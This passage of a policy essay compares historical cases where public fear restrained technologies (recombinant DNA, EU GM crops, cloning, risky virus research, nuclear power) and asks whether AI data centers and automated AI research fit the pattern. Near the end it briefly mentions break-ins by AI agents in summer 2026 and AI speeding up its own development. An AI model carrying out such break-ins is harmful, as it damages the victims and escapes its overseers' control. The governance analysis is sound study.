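| Dangerous pathogens, United States | Funding pauses, 2014–17 and from May 2025 | Some projects delayed or suspended |

### Scientists stop themselves

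Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. Scientists can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Fredrickson, who tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), had a stake in it because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, during the dispute that followed.

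In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and joining the genes of tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce this. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume work under safeguards, with only four or five voting against the final statement. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines of June 1976 ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they could prevent an escape, and reserved the riskier experiments for the higher grades.

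Almost none of this was a response to public fear. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. The prospect of outside control did concern the scientists, though. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits and government rules that might follow an accident, and Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

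### The Cambridge moratorium

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in the middle of a crowded city. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, had fought the university for years over parking and land, and he called public hearings after a local newspaper ran a story on "Biohazards at Harvard". On July 7, 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work in the city. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, limits it to P3 and P4 experiments, and Time's *Doomsday* describes a halt to P3 research that Harvard and MIT agreed to. The narrower version is more likely. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

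The council also asked for a review board of residents. Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral members, but the city manager rejected that in a letter to the council (Cambridge City Manager, 1976). The members he chose included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council adopted their recommendations in an ordinance in February, over Vellucci's opposition. It banned P4 work and required a city committee to oversee the rest of the research.

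Time called the new standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones, but they still mattered to some researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade an experiment that the NIH would have allowed. Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT and in New York. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory, because he feared delay in Cambridge. The city's rules moved some work elsewhere, which arguably made Cambridge residents safer, but the research continued.

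The rules did not drive the biotechnology industry away either. When the new company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while nearby cities might still impose any rules they liked. The Genetics Institute gave up on a site in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules, after meeting 200 worried residents. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

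Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry by making its position predictable. That is plausible, but Biogen's advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and companies would probably have accepted a lot of regulation to be there. Politicians' attitudes also changed. In 1982 Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company, which would bring jobs and taxes.

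### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy thought the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. His bill for a commission to study research like theirs passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) found that legislators introduced 14 more bills in 1976–78, after the NIH guidelines appeared, and that none became law.

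The bills varied widely in strength. Kennedy's 1977 proposal would have created a commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a milder House bill that would have applied the NIH safety rules, which didn't bind private laboratories, to all laboratories for two years. Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules such as Cambridge's, but withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the bill (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*).

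The danger then began to look smaller. A scientific meeting in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the people who had first raised the alarm now thought the work could be done completely safely, and that scientists were campaigning hard against Kennedy's bill. In September 1978 Genentech announced that it had made human insulin with modified bacteria. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year and again in the early 1980s.

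The scientists' own rules helped head off public control, because by mid-1976 Congress was choosing between a statute and the NIH guidelines rather than between a statute and no rules. University scientists also had reason to obey the guidelines, since the NIH could withdraw their grants. But self-regulation also provoked demands for control. Asilomar fanned the fears that the scientists meant to calm, according to Time, and Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. In my reading, the bills lost momentum once the scientists who had raised the alarm withdrew it, and a finding that the danger was real would probably have led to a law whatever had happened at Asilomar.

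Voters put little pressure on Congress either way. Even a decade later, more than 63% of Americans said they knew little or nothing about genetic engineering, but most supported the research (The Scientist's *US Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*). The Office of Technology Assessment (1987), which advised Congress, found that about a quarter of Americans thought people had no business meddling with nature.

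LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Defeating a law doesn't always protect a technology, as happened in West Germany. Research organizations blocked a planned gene technology law in 1980, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. Four years later the chemical company Hoechst applied to make insulin with modified bacteria in Frankfurt. In 1989 a state court ruled that the plant could not operate without a law that specifically allowed the technology. Parliament passed one in 1990, but Hoechst did not start production until 1998. In the meantime, Germans with diabetes could use imported insulin made the same way.

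### Europe stops approving modified crops

American farmers began planting GM soybeans, corn and cotton on a large scale in 1996. By 2004 GM varieties covered 85% of the country's soybean fields and nearly half its cornfields. For much of that period, the EU approved no new GM products.

Sources date the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) products differently because no law declared it. The United States dated it from October 1998, after the last approvals (InforMEA). In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal* gives August 2003 as the end, but that is when the World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a panel to hear the American complaint, and the panel found the moratorium still in force then.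 The EU says it ended the moratorium in 2004 by allowing the sale of a modified sweet corn (Just Food).

The EU's de facto moratorium held up more than 25 GM products, according to USTR, the US government's trade office. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, a figure they had reason to inflate (CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*). The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it did not rule on whether GM food was safe. Approvals had already resumed by then, so the ruling can't have caused the EU to restart them.

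Public fear had a more lasting effect on growing GM crops in Europe than on importing them. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops as food and animal feed, but its farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant corn first approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain. A 2015 law let governments ban cultivation without showing a safety risk, and 17 of the 28 member countries used it. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe.

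### Why Europe and not the United States?

The most popular explanation is mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The first American GM soybeans arrived that autumn. The timing fits, and the scandal surely made British shoppers trust officials less. But mad cow disease doesn't explain which governments acted. Britain had by far the most infected cattle and was not among the five that announced the block. Austria had not found any infected cows when more than 1.2 million people, over a fifth of its electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997.

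Whether Green parties were in government is not a much better predictor of which countries joined. In June 1999 they were in government in France and Italy, but not in Denmark, Greece or Luxembourg. Germany had Green ministers but did not join the five.

In Britain, the government favored GM crops, but pressure from shoppers led supermarkets to drop most GM food. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed within about a year. A few chains sold most of the country's groceries, so a handful of managers could close the market to GM food without a vote in parliament. Corporate buyers also restrained GM crops in the United States, on a smaller scale. After McDonald's and other big buyers turned away from GM potatoes, Monsanto stopped selling them in 2001. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat, partly because American farmers feared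 losing customers in Europe and Japan.

Labels made it easier for European shoppers to refuse genetically modified food. The EU began requiring them in the late 1990s, while national labeling did not become mandatory in the United States until 2022. But the labels were partly a result of public distrust, so they can't be its original cause.

Trust in regulators probably matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the food scandals. Americans had an established food regulator, while the EU didn't set up its own food safety agency until 2002. A general European dislike of new technology is the weakest explanation. *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues* reports that Americans, Canadians and Europeans had similarly favorable attitudes to biotechnology in general and to its medical uses. But in a 2001 survey for the European Commission, 71% of respondents in the EU said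 they did not want GM food. The first GM crops saved farmers work and money but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit, whereas modified bacteria produced insulin for patients.

Distrust alone would not have stopped approvals. The EU's procedure let a minority of governments block them, and the European Commission, which could have pressed ahead when governments deadlocked, preferred to wait. According to Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* (2006), the complaining countries blamed both national bans and this "wait-and-see" attitude. GMWatch's *WTO Ruling Against EU Unlikely to Increase GM Acceptance* credits consumers and campaigners instead. GMWatch campaigns against GM food, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the two accounts are compatible, since politicians used their veto on an issue where shoppers had already shown what they wanted.

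### Two Swiss votes

The Swiss voted twice on restricting genetic engineering. In June 1998 about two-thirds rejected an initiative that would have banned GM animals, the release of any GM organism and patents on modified animals and plants. Drug companies and scientists had warned that it would cripple medical research. On November 27, 2005, nearly 56% accepted a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, with a majority in every canton. The moratorium did not apply to research, and many farmers supported it because they hoped to sell their produce as GM-free.

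Swiss voters rejected a broad ban and, seven years later, accepted a narrow moratorium. Opinion may have hardened in that time, but a simpler explanation is that the moratorium cost less. Hardly any Swiss farmer lost income from it, because none was growing GM crops. Parliament has extended it several times.

### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. A Time/CNN poll taken within days found 89% of Americans considered cloning humans morally unacceptable, and 7% would clone themselves if they could.

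President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March 1997. Congress had already forbidden federal funding of research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones, in January 1996, months before Dolly the sheep was born. Attempts at a general ban failed. In February 1998 a bill got 42 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed in the Senate, with 54 against. The House passed a ban by 265 to 162 in 2001 and by 241 to 155 in 2003, but both bills died in the Senate.

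Nearly every senator opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research without ever placing them in a womb. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban both, while supporters of the research wanted to ban only the cloning of babies, and neither side would accept the other's bill. As many as 17 states had passed their own bans by 2017, according to Spivak and colleagues.

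In November 2001, a British court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman's womb, but left research to an existing licensing authority. Japan had banned cloned births in 2000, and Germany's 1990 embryo law prohibited cloning altogether. In a nonbinding declaration in 2005, the UN General Assembly called on countries to prohibit human cloning.

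No country, with or without a ban, has had a confirmed birth of a cloned person, so it is hard to credit the laws with much. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the technique on people would have meant many failed pregnancies, and infertile couples had other options. No industry had money at stake, and the American biotechnology companies' trade association supported a ban on cloned babies. Restraint was a real burden only in embryo research, where American scientists had to find private or state money. A team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 without federal funds, but by then researchers could make similar cells from ordinary skin.

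### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. Experiments that give an organism new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters thought the results would help governments watch for dangerous mutations in nature, but critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

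On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The pause affected 18 existing projects, but the NIH soon let several continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a new system for reviewing projects before funding them. The pause delayed work, but afterwards officials regulated only a small part of it.

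Public opinion had little to do with the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. That summer, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. A group of scientists called for a halt in July, and another group organized to defend the research. Newspapers covered the accidents, but Ebola dominated the health news by October, and few voters probably knew what gain-of-function meant.

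In a YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans thought that the Covid-19 virus had probably come from a laboratory in China. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that lack adequate oversight. It also suspended such research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. They had 120 days to do so but missed the deadline.

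Public opinion influenced the order more than it had the 2014 pause, but less than the poll suggests. People can believe in a laboratory leak without having a view on how the NIH should fund virology, and Republican politicians had spent years connecting the two. The government's biosecurity advisers had also recommended wider oversight in 2023, and the Biden administration had written a stricter policy due to take effect on May 6, 2025, the day after Trump signed his order. Some tightening would have come under either president, but the suspension went further than the advisers had recommended. By that summer the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might have to stop.

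## What separates the cases in which fear worked, and does AI fit them?

Public fear restrained technologies most often when people lost little by giving them up and had a substitute. It also helped if citizens could block them directly. AI data centers fit this pattern fairly well, but automated AI research inside companies fits it badly because restraint would be expensive, no town has to approve the work, and outsiders can't see it.

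### Fifteen cases side by side

The table scores fifteen cases from nuclear weapons, nuclear power and biotechnology, followed by two rows for AI. A substitute is another way to get most of what a technology offers, such as a coal plant in place of a reactor. Cost means the cost to whoever gives the technology up. Time runs from the event that alarmed people, or from the first serious political opposition if there was no such event, to the main government decision. A dash means there was no single decision.

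| Case | Harm people could see or feel | Veto point within public reach | Available substitutes | Cost of restraint | Rival state | Secrecy | Organized issue public | Years from alarm to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1954–63 | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Yes | Partly | Yes | 9 | Three powers stopped |
| Austria's reactor, 1977–78 | No | Yes | Yes | Medium | No | No | Yes | 1 | Never opened |
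| Italy's reactors, 1986–90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium | No | No | Yes | 1.5 | All closed |
| Germany's reactors, 2011 | Yes | Partly | Yes | High | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | All closed by 2023 |
| GM crops, EU, from 1996 | No | Yes | Yes | Low | No | No | Yes | 3 | Farmers grow very few |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | No | Partly | Yes | Low | No | No | Partly | 0.1 | No confirmed births |
| Sweden's reactors, 1979–80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium | No | No | Yes | 1 | Six of 12 closed, decades later |
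| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | No | Partly | Partly | 1 | 15 of 54 back by early 2026 |
| US reactors, from 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium | No | No | Yes | – | Delays, some cancellations |
| Gene splicing, US, 1974–77 | No | Partly | No | Low | No | No | Partly | 2 | Short pause, then rules |
| Risky virus research, US, 2014 | Partly | No | Partly | Low | No | Partly | No | 0.3 | Three-year funding pause |
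| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No | No | Partly | High | Yes | Yes | No | 0.3 | Went ahead |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | No | Partly | No | High | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | No freeze |
| European missiles, 1979–87 | No | Partly | No | High | Yes | Partly | Yes | 8 | Went ahead; treaty later removed them |
| France's reactors, 1974–88 | Late | No | Partly | High | No | Partly | Yes | – | Went ahead |
| **AI data centers** | Yes | Yes | Other sites | Medium | Partly | Partly | Yes, locally | Varies by town | 31 binding local measures |
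| **Automated AI research** | Hardly | No | Partly | High | Yes | Yes | Small | 3.7 so far | No legal limit |

### Which conditions track the outcome

The cases differ most clearly in how much countries would have had to give up by holding back. They would have had to give up a lot to forgo the hydrogen bomb, the European missiles, France's reactors or the weapons that the nuclear freeze would have stopped, and all of these went ahead. Only Germany and Japan accepted such a large sacrifice, both after Fukushima. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, puts German energy companies' potential extra profit from longer reactor lives at about €73 billion, yet Merkel reversed course within months.

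The availability of a substitute tracks the outcome about as well, partly because a substitute makes restraint easier. All six technologies at the top of the table had one, and none of the four that went ahead had a full one.

Veto points also matter. The six cases in which citizens could clearly block a decision all ended in closure, refusal or delay. The test ban succeeded without a veto point, but Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted limits on testing. In *Go Mobilize*, a longer study of the protests against modified crops, Harrison gives much of the credit to Europe's decentralized decisions, because activists needed to persuade only some national governments. He doubts that American states could do the same for AI, because a company that dislikes California's rules can move to Texas.

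Three of the four technologies with a rival state went ahead. But all four are weapons, which also tend to be secret and expensive, so the table can't isolate the effect of rivalry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. One argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread. On that view, the United States and China will need a shared idea of what a stable balance in AI looks like before they can agree on limits.

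Visible harm helps, but a movement can win without it. None of the six technologies with an obvious harm simply went ahead, yet Austria, the EU and the opponents of cloning acted without any disaster. A disaster may not be enough either. Chernobyl alarmed both Italy and France, but Italy closed its reactors while France, which had already built most of its program, kept going. Harrison concludes from the case of modified crops that a harmless event such as the birth of Dolly the sheep can set off a movement. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives more weight to real accidents, because opponents of nuclear power still cite them decades later.

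The presence of an organized issue public does surprisingly little to distinguish the cases in which fear worked from those in which it didn't. Three of the ten technologies that faced one went ahead, compared with one of the other five. The nuclear freeze campaign was the largest movement and failed to get a freeze. Organization probably matters more when the other conditions already favor restraint.

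### How much can fifteen cases show?

If the four failures were distributed at random among the fifteen cases, all four would be among the six expensive ones about one time in 91. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the table includes seven conditions, any of which could have matched the outcomes by chance, and it is hard to score a case impartially when you know how it ended. France, for example, could have burned imported fuel, as Italy did, so its cost might fairly count as medium. With that change, chance would produce a pattern at least as strong as the remaining one about one time in 13.

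The cases aren't independent either. Fukushima accounts for two rows, and the Cold War for four. If one accident had happened in a different decade, several scores might have changed.

Researchers also tend to choose cases because somebody showed restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* began with a brainstorm of situations in which someone gave up a valuable technology. Such a list can show that restraint happens but not how often fear fails to produce it, because it leaves out technologies such as in vitro fertilization, which alarmed many people in the 1970s and is now routine.

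In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, worries about the opposite bias. He argues that technologies nobody built leave few records, and that people later assume they would never have worked. For example, states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they began or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, but many still need analysis and their causes are often uncertain. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of gasoline engines, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation.

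### Data centers

Neighbors notice a data center, and local permit decisions or votes can stop it. A town that refuses one gives up tax revenue, a much smaller loss than a country takes when it closes its reactors.

The company's substitute is another site, which makes local opponents more likely to win and national restraint less likely to follow.

A planning board also can't control what happens inside the building. Korzekwa points out that inspectors would soon notice someone building a nuclear plant, but a data center training an AI can look like one updating a search engine.

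### Automated research inside companies

People outside an AI company can't watch its models do research. Independent scientists could measure fallout, but METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company was moving. Break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 made one danger visible, but a voter could worry about them without knowing that AI is speeding up its own development.

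AI development also isn't tied to one place. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a company may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, argues that limits on training are therefore far easier to enforce than limits on use. He also argues that a company could use a model capable of AI research to improve the next one without a large training run. Residents who blocked one building would hardly interrupt that work.

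Keeping a product off the market won't necessarily stop its development either. Korzekwa thinks restrictions on building nuclear plants also slowed the technology, because engineers learn by building. An AI company, however, can learn from models it never sells.

Governments have restricted research before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the American rules on gene splicing, which banned some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The government enforced those rules through federal grants. AI companies don't need those grants, so restricting them would take a new law or a power the government already has.

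AI development depends on things national governments can control. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. He also thinks few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track and interview them. If AI does the research, tracking people will no longer be enough. Until then, national governments have a usable veto point, but voters can use it only by influencing those governments.

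Harrison argues that a pause on training new models would let consumers keep the ones they already use, so the public might lose little at first. But AI companies would lose the future products they expect to earn revenue from, and they have the money to resist a pause.

Few people care strongly about slowing AI. *Scream if you want to move slower!*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, estimates that 300 people attended a London protest at its peak. That was far more than attended a protest by the campaign group PauseAI the previous summer, but the nuclear freeze rally in New York drew hundreds of thousands. Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, argues that such groups can grow very quickly if they connect local grievances to the larger danger. Germany's anti-nuclear movement is some evidence for this, since fights over particular plants helped create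 a national party. A campaign against data centers could grow the same way, though it would lose the members who care only about their electricity bills.

### What earlier comparisons conclude about AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies always spread. Harrison answers that individual inventors developed electricity and the telephone, whereas rich companies build frontier AI while governments worry about a rival. He thinks nuclear power and genetically modified crops are better comparisons because they also had powerful backers, who still lost some fights.

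Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points and that of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. He estimates 20 to 40 points for Reagan's turn toward arms control but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. The ranking is reasonable, but the numbers are guesses that Harrison made after two to four hours of research on most cases. He had also taken part in AI protests.

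AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* is more optimistic about restraint. It disputes the claim that a long pause would require a global police state, arguing that ordinary regulation could stifle AI for about fifty years while other industries carried on, as happened with American nuclear power.

That comparison probably gives regulation too much credit, since weak demand and high interest rates also stopped new reactors. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates American restraint on nuclear power to 1964, when a plant in California was canceled. But utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, so that cancellation was hardly the start of a national restraint.

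Maas falls between these views. He identifies three features that have helped restraint: a long development path with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged all three weak or absent for AI. The first two still are, because several companies sell each new generation of models. Public aversion has grown, and about two-thirds of Americans now think AI is developing too fast.

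Harrison's main reason for pessimism has also weakened. In 2023 he could find no party in power that wanted a pause. By late 2026 Congress had a bill for one, though it was far from passing. He also took reassurance from his belief that the biotechnology industry had outspent AI companies on lobbying, but that comparison is now out of date. American biotech firms spent over $140 million from 1998 to 2003, about $23 million a year, while rival AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026 alone, some of it in favor of regulation.

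### How long decisions took, and how long there may be

Eleven of the fifteen cases produced a datable decision to restrain. In nine of them, one country or the EU could act alone, and the median wait was one year and the longest three. The other two, the test ban and the removal of the European missiles, needed Soviet agreement and took nine and eight years. A slowdown that the United States imposed by itself could therefore come quickly, but one that depended on China might not.

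A decision can also take years to have an effect. Germany decided within four months of the Fukushima accident to close its nuclear reactors, but the last one ran for another twelve years.

For AI, the delay could be counted from March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. By December 2026 that delay was 3.7 years, already longer than in any of the cases where one government could act alone. If it is counted from the break-ins of July 2026 instead, the delay so far would not be unusual.

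The next national election is in November 2028, and the new president takes office the following January. If AI systems do most AI research within a few years, as Chan and colleagues think possible, the tenfold acceleration they describe would take about a year and a half, so it could begin and end between two national elections.

Waiting has a drawback even without an explosion, because AI would keep advancing. If Anthropic's progress continued at METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, the 23 months from December 2026 to the election would bring about three and a half years of progress at the old pace, and a nine-year wait would bring 17 years' worth.

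Delay also weakens the eventual law. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, a limit on training computation would have to be 9 to 3,600 times lower after two years to block the same capability. AI Impacts expects this progress to slow sharply during a long pause, because money and talent would leave the field. That may be right, but it would not offset the progress made before the pause began.

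These figures depend on automation arriving soon. If slow experiments or a shortage of computing power or data delay it, democracies may have as much time to respond as they had with nuclear reactors.

### Could a warning speed up the race?

A warning that AI is improving itself may persuade people that their country must develop such AI first, much as news of the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 built support for the hydrogen bomb. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

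Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice for two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced causes a catastrophe for both sides 15% of the time. C is the cost of that catastrophe, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. W, between 0 and 1, is how much the loser forgoes. For two evenly matched states, pausing is the better choice if

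- the rival pauses and C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × ½ − 1
- the rival races and C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × ½ − 1

The chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, s, is 0.85. The speed gained by racing, B, is 1.5 when the states are fairly sure what superintelligence requires. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), C must exceed about 1.6 when the rival pauses and about 8.9 when the rival races.

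A warning about an intelligence explosion can raise both C and W, because it describes both a disaster and a prize for whoever gets there first. If people come to believe W is 1 instead of 0.5, the first threshold rises from 0.3 to 1.6 and the second from 3.9 to 8.9. Someone who fears superintelligence but doubts that China would pause could reasonably prefer to race. Campaigners therefore have good reason to talk about verification as well as danger.

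The paper is a preprint, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, and the authors acknowledge that leaders who face elections may choose differently.

Rivalry doesn't always keep a weapons program going. Sweden ended its nuclear weapons program by 1968, although the Soviet Union was close by. According to Harrison, the public had turned against the bomb and the governing party risked splitting over it. But the program was also expensive, and the government doubted that a few bombs would deter anyone.

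### Routes faster than an election

Public opinion can influence AI development through employees, courts, investors and local officials, without a national vote. In March 2018, Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video. Harrison reports that 3,000 of them signed a letter of protest, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The protest changed what Google did but did not stop the work, which other contractors continued.

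Research has stopped this way too. Harvard scientists planned a flight in Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. About a month after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, published an objection, the project's advisers put the flight on hold. However, no company was counting on the results. Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show resistance to a strong temptation is that it was uncertain who would profit. AI differs in this respect, because the companies developing it know who would profit.

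Courts can act quickly once a law gives opponents grounds to sue, as Japanese courts did against restarted reactors. No American law limits automated AI research, so opponents would need other grounds, such as damage from a hacking incident. Pressure through investors would be less direct, with delays to data centers potentially costing them money, as delays to reactors did.

Politicians may also act before anyone votes, as Merkel did 13 days before a state election that her party lost anyway. Presidential candidates will spend much of 2027 deciding what to say about AI, and members of Congress face primaries before November 2028. Trump cannot run again, so he feels this pressure mainly through his party.

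Politicians could learn from the 2026 results to fear voters' anger over data centers, but they saw hardly any sign that a candidate lost votes by letting companies automate their research.
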